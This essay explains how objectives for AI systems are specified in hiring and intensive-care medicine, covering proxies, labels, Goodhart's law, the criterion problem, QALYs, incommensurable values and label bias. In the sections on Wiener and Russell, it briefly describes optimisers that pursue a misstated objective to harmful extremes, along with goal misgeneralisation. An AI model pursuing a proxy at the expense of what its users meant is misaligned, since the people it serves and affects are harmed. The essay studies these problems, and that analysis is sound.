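# Specifying what AI systems should optimise in hiring and medicine

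## What an optimising system needs to be told

Objective specification is the step in building an AI system where people decide what it should maximise or minimise. This takes almost no thought for a chess program, because the rules of chess define a win, but a great deal for a program that ranks job applicants or recommends treatments. Employers want good hires and patients want good care, but an optimiser needs a number, so somebody has to choose one that stands in for each goal. Choosing that number is one of the central problems of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Psychologists who design tests have worked on a version of this problem for about a century.

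The problem already arises every day in hiring. For *The State of AI in HR 2026*, SHRM, the American association for human-resources (HR) staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025. It found that 39% of organisations, and 60% of the very large ones, used AI in HR. Recruiting was the most common use, at 27% of organisations. Some of that is clerical work such as booking interviews, but SHRM (2026), in a recap of a forum on the findings, also lists résumé screening and candidate matching among the common uses. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), a notice from an accountants' institute in Wisconsin, reports that 73% of hiring managers use AI in their hiring decisions and that 65% said AI rejects applicants before any person looks at them. The two surveys asked different people different questions. A manager who pastes two résumés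 into a chatbot might well count in the survey WICPA reports but not in SHRM's, so 27% is probably the better guide to what organisations have formally adopted.

Few of these employers seem to know what they are getting from AI. In SHRM's survey, 56% said they had no formal measure of whether their AI spending had succeeded. The *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (Hogarth and McCartney, 2026), a survey of over 1,000 British HR and people professionals, found that more organisations track how long a hire takes (31%) than measure the return on their recruitment spending (19%).

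### From a wish to a number

Suppose a company runs a call centre and receives 2,000 applications for 40 jobs. Its managers want good hires. That is their goal, meaning what people want from a decision, whether or not anyone can state it exactly. If asked to be more specific, the managers will probably talk about job performance, which is a construct, an abstract quality that someone sets out to measure. Nobody can measure job performance directly, as they can height. But the company does have a score from one to five that supervisors give each new employee at the end of the first year. This score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal they cannot measure directly.

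If the company builds a model to predict that score, the score is also the target variable, the quantity that builders design a system to predict or raise. The score can be both a proxy and a target variable because the first term describes its relation to the goal and the second its role in the system. The 4 that a supervisor gave one employee is a label, the recorded value of the target variable for one past case.

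Training then needs an objective, the formula that an optimiser tries to make as large or as small as possible. A common choice is the average squared error,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the application that past employee $i$ once sent in, $y_i$ is that employee's label, and $f(x_i)$ is the score the model predicts. Training adjusts the model until the average is small. The managers' goal enters this formula only through the $y_i$. If supervisors tend to give high scores to people who never complain, then a well-trained model will rank highly the applicants who look as if they will never complain.

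The medical example is a patient in intensive care with a severe infection and dangerously low blood pressure. Every few hours, a clinician decides how much fluid to give and what dose to give of a drug that tightens the blood vessels. The goal is good care. The construct might be recovery, and a convenient proxy is whether the patient is alive 90 days later, since hospitals can usually find out. The label for each past patient is then "alive" or "dead".

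Unlike in the call centre, the decisions come in a sequence, and each one changes the patient's condition before the next. The system produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as what dose to give for a particular set of readings. The objective is usually a reward, which is a score for each step or outcome. The simplest version gives +1 if the patient is alive at 90 days, −1 if not, and nothing along the way. Under this reward, a patient who walked home after a week and a patient who spent all 90 days on a ventilator both count as +1.

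### Three kinds of system

The call-centre model's objective covers only predicting an outcome. A person chose the separate rule of ranking the 2,000 applicants by their predicted scores and inviting the top 40. That rule assumes that the 40 highest scorers make the best intake. Even if the predictions are accurate, they may not, for example if the centre needs ten people who speak Spanish.

The intensive-care system is an example of reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm searches for a policy that earns a high total reward. Formally it looks for the policy that maximises

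$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Bigr],$$

the expected sum of the rewards $r_t$ at each step $t$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nobody tells the algorithm which dose is right. It favours whatever doses the records, or a simulation, associate with higher totals. So the reward has to carry more weight here than a label does in ordinary prediction. A model trained to copy doctors' doses would at worst repeat doctors' habits. A reinforcement-learning policy can arrive at a treatment that no doctor uses, and the case for preferring that treatment then rests on the reward and on how well the data support the estimate.

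The target for a language model, a system that generates text, can begin as prose. A hospital might write a page on what a good discharge letter contains, or an employer might write one on what to look for in a résumé. They can use the page in training or in prompting. In training, a grader (a person or a second model) scores each output against the criteria, and the training process raises the expected score, which makes the score a reward like any other. In prompting, the page goes into the model's instructions. Nothing is optimised at that point, and the employer never has to pick a target variable.

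Instructions in ordinary language partly solve the problem of specifying an objective. "Prefer people who have dealt with angry customers" is closer to what a manager means than a supervisor's score from one to five. But the model still has to interpret the words, and its interpretation comes from earlier training, which another company carried out with its own objectives.

Most of this work assumes that success can be expressed as one number to maximise. Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student in computer science, described that assumption in KDnuggets' 2016 article *The Hard Problems AI Can’t (Yet) Touch*, writing that prediction and reinforcement learning both presuppose "a single scalar quantity whose maximization equates to success". Lipton asked what that quantity could be for a doctor, who has to weigh saving a limb against prolonging life, when patients would differ on which matters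 more. Lipton thought AI might stay confined to narrow pattern recognition until people learned to specify such objectives, but developers went ahead with the measures they already had, and AI moved beyond those narrow tasks.

### The purpose and the machine

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) is the usual starting point for the alignment version of the problem. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another example, a machine learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points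 even if the country does not survive. Wiener therefore advised people who cannot step in once a machine is running to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

Hiring and medicine may not meet the condition in that advice, since a recruiter can overrule a ranking and a doctor can ignore a suggested dose, unlike someone watching missiles launch. But Wiener worried about information as well as speed. The power to stop a machine is of little use to someone who cannot tell that it needs stopping. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles work but the patient cannot stand because the brain gets no signal about where the limbs are. The call centre is in roughly this state, because it will never find out how the 1,960 people it turned away would have done.

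Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the argument its best-known modern form in *Human Compatible* (2019). He criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine finds actions that achieve it. A capable optimiser pursues the objective its builders wrote down, even if they meant something else, so a mistake in the objective does more harm as the system becomes more capable. Russell's example is King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for.

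Russell also argues that an objective usually mentions only some of the things a system can affect, and that the optimiser will often push the rest to extreme values because it loses nothing by doing so and may gain a little. In the bottle factory, the objective counts output but not unsold stock. In the intensive-care example, it counts survival at 90 days but not the loss of fingers or toes, which high doses of drugs that tighten the blood vessels can cause. The simple reward above would therefore favour a policy that achieved a tiny gain in survival by causing such losses. *Determining the objective (function)*, a set of university course slides by Conitzer, says that simple objectives do well in the lab but have unintended side effects in reality. One of the news stories cited there concerns Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares when demand exceeds supply, at the time of the London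 attack of June 2017.

The bottle factory was good at pursuing a bad objective, but a bad result can also come from pursuing a good objective poorly. Wiener's article gives an example in the draughts (checkers) programs of the day, which had a perfectly stated goal, to win. They adjusted their own strategy by checking which weighting of the pieces, their mobility and so on best matched the games they had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them, but they were clumsy at finishing a game because they applied one strategy from the opening to the end.

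The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Suppose the call-centre model predicts supervisors' scores badly for people who have only worked in restaurants. More data on such people should help, and testing the model on past employees whose records were not used in training would reveal the fault. Now suppose the model predicts every score exactly, but the supervisors gave high scores for meekness. The model would pass the same test perfectly, and more data would not help. Harder optimisation can make matters worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to a goal once people use it as a target.

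Alignment researchers also describe goal misgeneralisation, which is easy to confuse with either fault. A system trained on a sound objective can learn to competently pursue a different goal that was only correlated with the objective in the training data. Rewriting the objective may do little to fix this, since the objective was already sound.

### A goal with an answer key

Some goals in medicine can be stated almost as exactly as a win at draughts. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions and orders tests until it commits to a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system named the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, while physicians managed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22%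 without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, so the comparison leaves out teams of specialists, but the margin is very large.

The study could produce such figures because every case in the journal has a published answer. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the scoring. One language model held the full case file and disclosed a finding only when the doctor or the AI asked for it. A second graded the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale written by physicians. A 4 or a 5 counted as correct, because at that level any remaining inaccuracy would leave the patient's management largely unchanged. Physicians then regraded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 from human doctors. Their agreement with the grading model,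 measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought the model's grade was too strict. A score of 4 or more is still a proxy for naming the right disease, but it is a close one, and the cutoff has a stated clinical reason.

The objective is no longer exact once a second aim is added. Nori and colleagues also counted the cost of each work-up, partly to discourage indiscriminate testing, and acknowledged that they were using money as a stand-in for several things, including invasiveness and waiting time. One configuration of MAI-DxO reached 79.9% accuracy at $2,397 a case, and another reached 85.5% at $7,184. The second therefore spent about $85,000 more on tests and visits for each additional correct diagnosis. Somebody has to decide whether that is too much, because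 the case files don't establish what a correct diagnosis is worth, or to whom.

The right treatment is harder to specify than the right diagnosis. Suppose two people in their eighties have the same lymphoma, correctly diagnosed. Chemotherapy might give either of them some extra months, including several weeks in hospital. One accepts it and the other declines and goes home, and both may have chosen well, so a journal could not print a single right answer for the case. EconoTimes points out that the simulations did not establish treatment quality or patient outcomes. Microsoft plans to compare MAI-DxO's assessments with those of physicians in a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but has given no start date.

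The call centre has not solved even the part of the problem that the diagnosticians have solved, because no record exists of which forty of the 2,000 applicants were the right ones.

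## Why "a good hire" and "good care" resist exact statement

If the call centre could hire all 2,000 applicants and watch each of them work for ten years, it would have no missing data, but the managers might still be unable to name the best forty. Some employees would be borderline cases of "reliable". Some would be fast and others kind, with no obvious way to decide which matters more. Callers and the finance department might also choose different groups of forty.

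A missing outcome is one obstacle to stating the goal exactly. Others are vague words, conflicting values and disagreement between stakeholders (people with a claim on how a decision is made). Distinguishing these obstacles is useful because better records help a lot with a missing outcome but much less with the rest.

### The criterion problem

Personnel psychologists check a selection test against some measure of job performance, which they call a criterion. The difficulty of finding a good criterion is known as the criterion problem. In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike used the term "ultimate criterion" for everything an organisation is ultimately trying to achieve when it selects or trains people for a given kind of work. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), which quotes his definition, describes the ultimate criterion as an abstraction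 far removed from actual measures. For the call centre, it would include the calls nobody recorded and the new colleagues an employee helped to train.

The measures an employer can actually take usually leave out part of the ultimate criterion (deficiency) and include things unrelated to it (contamination). In an office job example from Texas Wesleyan University's textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion*, the actual measure omits filing efficiency and creativity but includes how well liked and how attractive the employee is.

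The American armed services ran into both faults when they checked their entrance test against recruits' training grades. Those grades came largely from written tests, so they could depend more on verbal ability than the job does and leave out the handling of equipment. According to the National Research Council, contamination does most harm when the irrelevant factor is correlated with whatever the selection test measures. The same should hold for a model that reads applications. Variation in supervisors' scores due to mood mostly averages out over many employees, but if supervisors favour people from their own university, the model can learn that preference from the universities listed in applications.

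A supervisor's rating can be contaminated by the prediction it is supposed to check. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from SIOP, the American society for industrial and organisational psychology, gives the example of a supervisor who rates someone's decision-making after learning that the person got a top score on a reasoning test. The rating may then reflect the test score as much as the person's ability. A call centre that showed supervisors its model's predictions would have the same problem, and the model would look more accurate than it was.

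Better measurement helps only up to a point. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, points out that researchers can check a test against a criterion but generally have nothing to check the criterion against. The military project Gottfredson was writing for was developing at least 16 kinds of performance measure. Gottfredson argues that choosing among them is ultimately a judgement about how much the organisation values different types of performance.

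One of that project's tests shows how much can depend on this judgement. The Marine Corps scored riflemen by giving 60% of the weight to a core of basic infantry tasks, 25% to live firing and 15% to more advanced tasks. Scores on land navigation, one of the core tasks, had a correlation of 0.51 with the marines' general technical aptitude, while live firing scores had a correlation of only 0.13. Live firing was measured less reliably, but the gap is about as wide after correcting for that. If the Marines had put more weight on live firing and less on land navigation, the same aptitude test would have looked like a worse predictor of a good rifleman.

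### Vague words

An employee who is late once a year is reliable and one who is late every day is not, but nobody can say exactly how many late mornings make an employee unreliable. Philosophers call words like "reliable" vague, and their standard example is "heap", applied to a pile of sand that loses one grain at a time. *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that designers of AI systems tend to rely, often without noticing, on one of three philosophical accounts of where vagueness comes from.

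One explanation is that "reliable" has a sharp border, but people don't know where it is. A designer who believes this will collect more information, typically by observing people's choices and inferring the preferences behind them. The call centre might study its managers' past decisions to estimate the cut-off they were using. Dobbe and colleagues object that there is sometimes too little behaviour to learn from, and that watching people closely enough to learn more can amount to surveillance.

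Another account attributes the vagueness to language. The boundary of a term like "a good hire" is wherever a community of speakers puts it, and two communities can put it in different places without either being wrong. The designer's job is then to get the people concerned to agree on a working definition, and to expect revisions. Dobbe and colleagues associate much of the research on mathematical definitions of fairness with this account, and object that those definitions can leave out much of what people outside the field mean by fairness.

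On the last account, the vagueness is in the world itself. Even someone who knew every fact would have no reason to draw the border in one place over another, and no specification could capture everything people value. The matching form of feedback is refusal, in which the people affected reject a system as unsuitable. Designers who accept this view would keep open the option of not building the system. Dobbe and colleagues doubt that refusal alone leads to anything better. They want designers to use all three kinds of feedback and add formal channels for dissent, because they think mathematics cannot settle what "safe" or "fair" should mean in a given place.

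An employer can make many words in a job description exact by stipulation. For example, it can publish a rule that more than three late mornings in a quarter counts as unreliable. The cutoff is arbitrary, but some cutoff is needed. Ruth Chang's *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* (2022) uses stipulation to distinguish vague cases from hard ones. An arbitrary stipulation can resolve a case that is merely vague, but in a hard case something remains unresolved afterwards. If a hospital stipulated that chemotherapy is better than going home, a patient torn between the two would still be torn.

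### Length of life against quality of life

Health economists do have a way of putting the two on one scale. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, multiplies each period of life by a weight for its quality and adds up the results:

$$\text{QALYs} = \sum_i q_i\, t_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the number of years spent in health state $i$ and $q_i$ is the weight of that state. Full health has a weight of 1 and death a weight of 0. One way to find the weights is to ask people for trades. If they would give up ten years with some condition in return for seven in full health, the condition gets a weight of 0.7.

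Take one of the elderly patients with lymphoma from the previous section, with invented numbers. Without chemotherapy, the patient can expect 12 months at a weight of 0.8, which makes 0.80 QALYs. With it, the patient can expect six months of treatment at 0.4 and then 12 months at 0.7, which makes 0.90, so chemotherapy scores higher. But if this patient hates hospitals so much that the months of treatment get a weight of 0.1, the total falls to 0.75 and going home scores higher. The conflict between a longer life and a better one therefore remains in the choice of weights.

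Much of the dispute about QALYs concerns whose weights to use. Health services often take them from surveys of the general public, but people who live with a condition frequently rate it as less bad than outsiders do. Disability advocates raise a more serious objection. If a disability has a weight of 0.6, ten more years of life count as 6 QALYs for a disabled person and 10 for someone in full health, so a service that maximises QALYs would save the person in full health first. American law bars Medicare, the public insurer for older people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. Adding up QALYs also ignores how they are distributed, since ten extra years for one person count the same as one extra year for each of ten people.

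The best defence of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) is that a health service with a fixed budget has to trade length of life against quality of life somehow, and an explicit rate for that trade is easier to criticise than a hidden one. This seems right for budgets, but it does not show that every pair of options has a ranking. Herlitz (2024), in *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting*, observes that the rule "maximise expected QALYs per dollar" often determines exactly what decision makers should do. Herlitz would rather accept that such criteria leave some options unranked, and let public deliberation choose among them.

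### Options on a par

Two options are incommensurable, in the sense most useful here, when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. The usual case for thinking that such pairs exist is the small-improvement argument. For a patient choosing between chemotherapy on a shared ward and going home, it runs as follows:

1. Chemotherapy on a shared ward is neither better nor worse for this patient than going home.
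2. Chemotherapy with a private room is better than chemotherapy on a shared ward.
3. Chemotherapy with a private room is still not better than going home.
4. If chemotherapy on a shared ward and going home were equally good, anything better than the former would also be better than the latter. By premises 2 and 3, this is not so.
5. Therefore chemotherapy on a shared ward is not better than going home, not worse, and not equally good.

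The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is plausible because a private room seems almost irrelevant to whether to spend some of one's last months in hospital at all. If the two options were exactly equally good, a private room should make hospital the better one.

Chang concludes in *Hard Choices* (2017) that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. A separate argument is meant to show that parity differs from incomparability. In it, the original chemotherapy is the first in a long series of regimes, each slightly more painful than the last. The final regime is plainly worse than going home, so the two can be compared. Chang holds that a small change in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so the original chemotherapy must be comparable with going home too. Critics have replied that this resembles the puzzle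 of the heap, where a series of harmless steps ends in a false conclusion.

Other philosophers accept that the choice is hard but not that it needs a fourth relation. Perhaps one option is better and the patient doesn't know which. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) retells Chang's answer, in which a diner chooses between apple pie and lemon sorbet on taste alone. The diner has tried both and is the authority on how they taste, yet adding whipped cream to the pie may not settle the choice. This argument works well for desserts but less well for chemotherapy, because most patients have never had it and cannot try it first.

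Vagueness is harder to rule out. *The small improvement argument* (2008), published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, contends that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the word "better". It may be neither true nor false that chemotherapy with a private room is better than going home, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh report that some philosophers prefer this explanation because everyone already accepts vagueness, whereas parity is a new and more mysterious relation. Philosophers have not settled the question, but a designer may not need to wait for them, because on either view more data about the patient might not reveal a ranking, however much is collected.

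### The reply from decision theory

Decision theorists have a strong reply to the claim that some values are too different for a common scale. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a scale exists for anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions. These conditions concern lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each, as treatments are. For lotteries $L$ and $M$, $L \succsim M$ means "this person likes $L$ at least as much as $M$", $\succ$ means strict preference and $\sim$ means indifference.

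- **Completeness:** for any $L$ and $M$, either $L \succsim M$ or $M \succsim L$, or both.
- **Transitivity:** if $L \succsim M$ and $M \succsim N$, then $L \succsim N$.
- **Continuity:** if $L \succ M \succ N$, there is a probability $p$ for which $M \sim pL + (1-p)N$.
- **Independence:** $L \succsim M$ exactly when $pL + (1-p)N \succsim pM + (1-p)N$, for any $N$ and any $p$ above 0 and up to 1.

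If all four hold, there is a function $u$ that gives each outcome a number, such that

$$L \succsim M \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathbb{E}_L[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_M[u].$$

The utility function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. To construct it for a patient, an analyst sets full recovery at 1 and the worst outcome at 0, then asks the patient to compare living with some condition for certain with a gamble between those two outcomes. If the patient finds the two options equally attractive when the chance of full recovery is 0.7, the condition has a utility of 0.7. Health economists use this question, called the standard gamble, as another way to find QALY weights.

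The theorem builds a common unit for survival and dignity out of the patient's choices, so it does not require one to exist already. A person can care about many distinct things and still rank every combination of them, as shoppers do with apples and oranges. Wang (2025) makes this point in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* by arguing that incommensurability is a relation between options, not between objectives. Some critics of single objectives overlook this. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a utility function presupposes a total ordering, and that value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, denies that such an ordering exists.

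Pluralists need to deny completeness. Suppose the patient's preferences match the small-improvement argument, and let $A$ be chemotherapy on a shared ward, $A^+$ the same with a private room, and $B$ going home. The patient prefers neither $A$ nor $B$ to the other, so any utility function would need $u(A) = u(B)$. The patient prefers $A^+$ to $A$, so $u(A^+) > u(A)$. Then $u(A^+) > u(B)$, so the patient should prefer chemotherapy with a private room to going home. But the patient doesn't, so no utility function fits. Calling the patient indifferent between $A$ and $B$ and between $A^+$ and $B$ would save completeness but violate transitivity.

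The other axioms have critics too. People's choices in Allais's paradox violate independence, and *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (Kloumann and Tygert, 2020) includes the paradox in a long case against relying on a single number. But that dispute is about how people treat risk, and it would arise even for someone who could rank every treatment.

People can pick one of two options without liking it more, which weakens the argument by defenders of completeness that a patient has to do something and thereby reveals a preference. A better defence is that gaps in preferences can leave a person worse off. A patient could give up chemotherapy with a private room in order to go home, and then give up going home for chemotherapy on a shared ward. Neither switch goes against a preference, yet the patient ends up with a worse version of the original treatment. According to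 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome thinks this need not be irrational if the patient disowns the earlier choice. Chang goes further and regards the freedom to change direction at some loss as part of what hard choices are for. In Chang's view, a person can also commit to one option, which creates a reason to stick with it. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Hard choices, Fredkin's paradox and is ethics a waste of time* (2018) applies the idea to treatment decisions that set relief of suffering against support for life, and concludes that deliberation still makes sense when the other reasons have run out.

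The theorem is beyond dispute, but it is conditional, and it does not provide a ranking for a patient whose preferences are incomplete. A system with a single reward ranks every pair of options anyway. Goodman infers that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices. Wang thinks this inference moves too quickly from a theory of human reasons to machines that do not respond to reasons. Wang's narrower objection is that an optimiser cannot tell a hard choice from a tie.

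Reporting several objectives separately does not fully solve this. Wang describes a study of liver transplants that simulated hundreds of allocation rules and recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, and transport distances for each. The researchers discarded every rule that another rule beat on all counts and left the remaining choice to policymakers. This division of labour is sensible, but the remaining list does not show which comparisons are hard. Such a list would include both no treatment and a treatment that adds a year of life but requires one more minute in a waiting room, even though choosing between them is easy.

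### Rankings of whole populations

A complete ranking is even harder to defend when decisions affect how many people live as well as how well they live. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) draws on proofs from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares such outcomes. One proof, by Gustaf Arrhenius, starts with a population whose members all have excellent lives. The first step makes them slightly happier and adds a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living, which does not seem to make things worse. The second step replaces this mixture with a population of the same size in which everyone is equally well off, just above the level of the people added. If enough people were added, anyone who cares about equality should find this at least as good. The third step improves every life a little, which is surely better. The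 result is an enormous population of lives still barely worth living, ranked above the original excellent lives. Most people find that unacceptable, but a complete and transitive ranking can avoid it only by rejecting one of the steps.

Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any one of these rejections into a machine while people agree so little about them, and suggests leaving some comparisons undecided. At least two comparisons in the circle must be undecided, because if only one were, the others would settle it by transitivity. Eckersley's argument is one motive for designing machines that are uncertain about their objective.

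Eckersley's proof does not apply directly to the lymphoma patient, whose choice does not affect who else exists, and it is even less relevant to a call centre. It applies more naturally to a health service that divides its money between fertility treatment and intensive care. Eckersley conjectures that similar results hold for conflicts between freedom, knowledge and fairness.

### Aims that stay unstated

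Even if everyone had complete preferences, their preferences would differ. In Eckersley's example of a medical system, as told by MIT Technology Review, one treatment maximises life span, another minimises suffering and a third minimises cost. A family, a patient and an insurer could each choose a different one, even if they all had enough information and understood it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would give each of them a scale but no way to combine the scales.

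People often handle such disagreements by not stating their aims. Coyle and Weller warn in the subtitle of their 2020 *Science* article, *“Explaining” machine learning reveals policy challenges*, that making objectives explicit "may expose policy trade-offs that had previously been implicit and obscured". The economist Diane Coyle develops the point in *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, published by Brookings. People who disagree about whether prison is for retribution or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines. A government can set the criteria for emergency business loans without deciding whether it most wants to save jobs or to get its money back, but it has to decide before an algorithm can award the loans.

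Coyle's main example is the algorithm that produced British school grades in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled exams. The government wanted both to prevent grade inflation at each school and to treat individual pupils fairly, but had not said publicly which mattered more. The algorithm put most weight on matching each school's past results, so it marked down strong pupils at schools that had usually done badly. It did not apply this adjustment to small classes, which were common at private schools. After a few days of uproar, the government replaced the results with teachers' predictions.

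Ambiguity can also harm people, since a rejected applicant can hardly challenge a standard that nobody has stated. Coyle grants that more openness about aims might eventually be healthy, though uncomfortable, and exempts cases such as diagnosis, where doctor and patient want the same thing. Hiring is rarely like that. Two interviewers can agree on an applicant because one expects her to sell more and the other expects her to calm angry callers, without ever discussing which matters more. Someone training a model on their behalf has to choose one of these aims or decide how much each should count.

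## Turning a goal into a recorded target variable

The person who trains a model for those two interviewers may never meet either of them. The call centre gets from a goal to a list of forty names in five steps, and different people decide at each one:

1. The managers have a goal, which is to make good hires.
2. They or the HR staff name a construct, such as job performance.
3. An analyst looks for a variable that could measure it and picks the supervisors' score from one to five, mainly because the personnel database already holds it.
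4. Supervisors supply the labels. They gave the scores years ago, perhaps to decide on pay rises, without knowing that a model would one day learn from them.
5. The managers, or the company that sells them the software, set a decision rule, such as inviting the 40 applicants with the highest predicted scores.

Applicants have no say at any step. The analyst's choice in step 3 determines what the system will look for, though the managers may believe they settled the important question at the start and left only technical work.

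### How a team settles on a target

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) studied a choice of this kind at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them spent six months as a data scientist. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and its project manager wanted to improve the quality of these leads.

Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer stocked the car the person wanted. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they settled on leads that a given dealer could finance. But few dealers shared their lending decisions with the company, so the team turned to credit scores. It had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that overlapped (476–525 from one supplier, 451–500 from another).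 The business analysts then recalled a rule of thumb that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team defined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. The model did little better than chance for people near that score, and the company eventually halted the project.

Each of these moves was reasonable given the available data. The finished system could have meant that a person with a score of 490 never heard from a dealer, though nobody decided that this should happen. According to Passi and Barocas, the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of their choices, and the cost and availability of data did far more to shape the target. The earlier target was not obviously fairer. A model of dealers' past decisions would have given everyone some chance of a match but also repeated the dealers' prejudices. This was one project at one company, though the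 researchers saw similar dynamics in several of its other projects.

The same thing can easily happen in hiring. An employer who wants personable sales staff may find "personable" too hard to measure and use sales figures instead. The system then selects for high predicted sales, and some of the people it selects may not be personable at all.

### Testing the measure

Social scientists have methods for checking whether a measure captures what its users think it does. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) adapts them to AI systems, beginning with reliability. A reliable measure gives similar results at different times if the thing it measures has not changed. In the paper's example of an unreliable measure, a New York school district estimated teachers' effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores, and a teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and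 96 the next. A call centre could test reliability by asking supervisors to score the same employees again a month later.

A supervisor who dislikes an employee can consistently score them too low, so a reliable measure may still be wrong. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the construct it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of it, which the table applies to the supervisors' scores.

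| Aspect | Question | Possible check at the call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | See whether employees whom everyone admires score well |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | List what the job involves and look for what the score leaves out |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same construct? | Compare the scores with experts' grades for recorded calls |
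| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up other constructs by mistake? | Look for unexplained correlations with age or accent |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that did not go into it? | See whether customers of high scorers call back less often |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded ideas about the construct? | See whether scores rise after good training |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Find out who loses jobs or pay because of the scores |

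These checks test the labels themselves, whereas the usual test on records kept out of training treats the labels as correct. Convergent validity can still mislead if the trusted measure has the same flaw as the label. For example, two scores for the risk of reoffending will tend to agree if both rely on arrests, even though arrests miss many crimes and the police arrest some innocent people.

None of this establishes that the construct was the right one to aim at. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues want reviewers of health research to ask that question separately (*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, 2026). Even with a perfect measure of job performance, the call centre would still have to decide whether to give some weight to offering jobs to people who have been out of work for years. But Coston, Kawakami and colleagues treat validity as a precondition for judging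 whether a system fits its stakeholders' values, because that is very hard to judge if the system predicts something other than what people think it predicts (*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, 2022).

### An accurate model of the wrong outcome

Some notation makes the problem easier to see. Following Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, let $Y^*$ be the outcome that people want to know about, such as job performance, and let $Y$ be the one in the records, such as a supervisor's score. Suppose both are on the same scale, and call the difference $B = Y - Y^*$. With enough data, a flexible model trained to minimise squared error approaches the average label of people with features $x$:

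$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x] = \mathbb{E}[Y^* \mid X=x] + \mathbb{E}[B \mid X=x].$$

If supervisors' errors depend only on their mood, the last term is roughly constant and the model still ranks applicants correctly. The ranking can go wrong when that term depends on $x$. Suppose supervisors mark people with a strong regional accent down by 0.6 on average, and the model can partly infer accents from home addresses. In the extreme case where it infers them perfectly, an applicant with such an accent whose true performance would be 3.8 gets a prediction of 3.2. The model wrongly ranks this applicant below someone without the accent whose true performance would be 3.5, even though it predicts the supervisors' scores for both people exactly.

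This is label choice bias, the error that arises when the label differs systematically from the construct. As with the supervisors who rewarded meekness, more data would not remove it and the usual test would not reveal it. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes it as harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias.

### People with no recorded outcome

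The formula above also assumes that the records cover everyone, but the call centre has scores only for people it hired. Researchers call this problem selective labels. If $D=1$ means "hired", the model learns $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x, D=1]$, which may be a poor predictor of scores for applicants in general.

For example, suppose the interviewers normally reject people with no experience, but make an exception for a few who are very calm on the phone, and nobody records the calmness. The inexperienced employees in the records then do very well, so a model trained on those records will rank inexperienced applicants highly, although most of them lack the quality that got the others hired. The model can also rank applicants too low. If the company never hired anyone over 60, the records contain no evidence about people that age, and the model's predictions for them are guesses based on younger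 employees.

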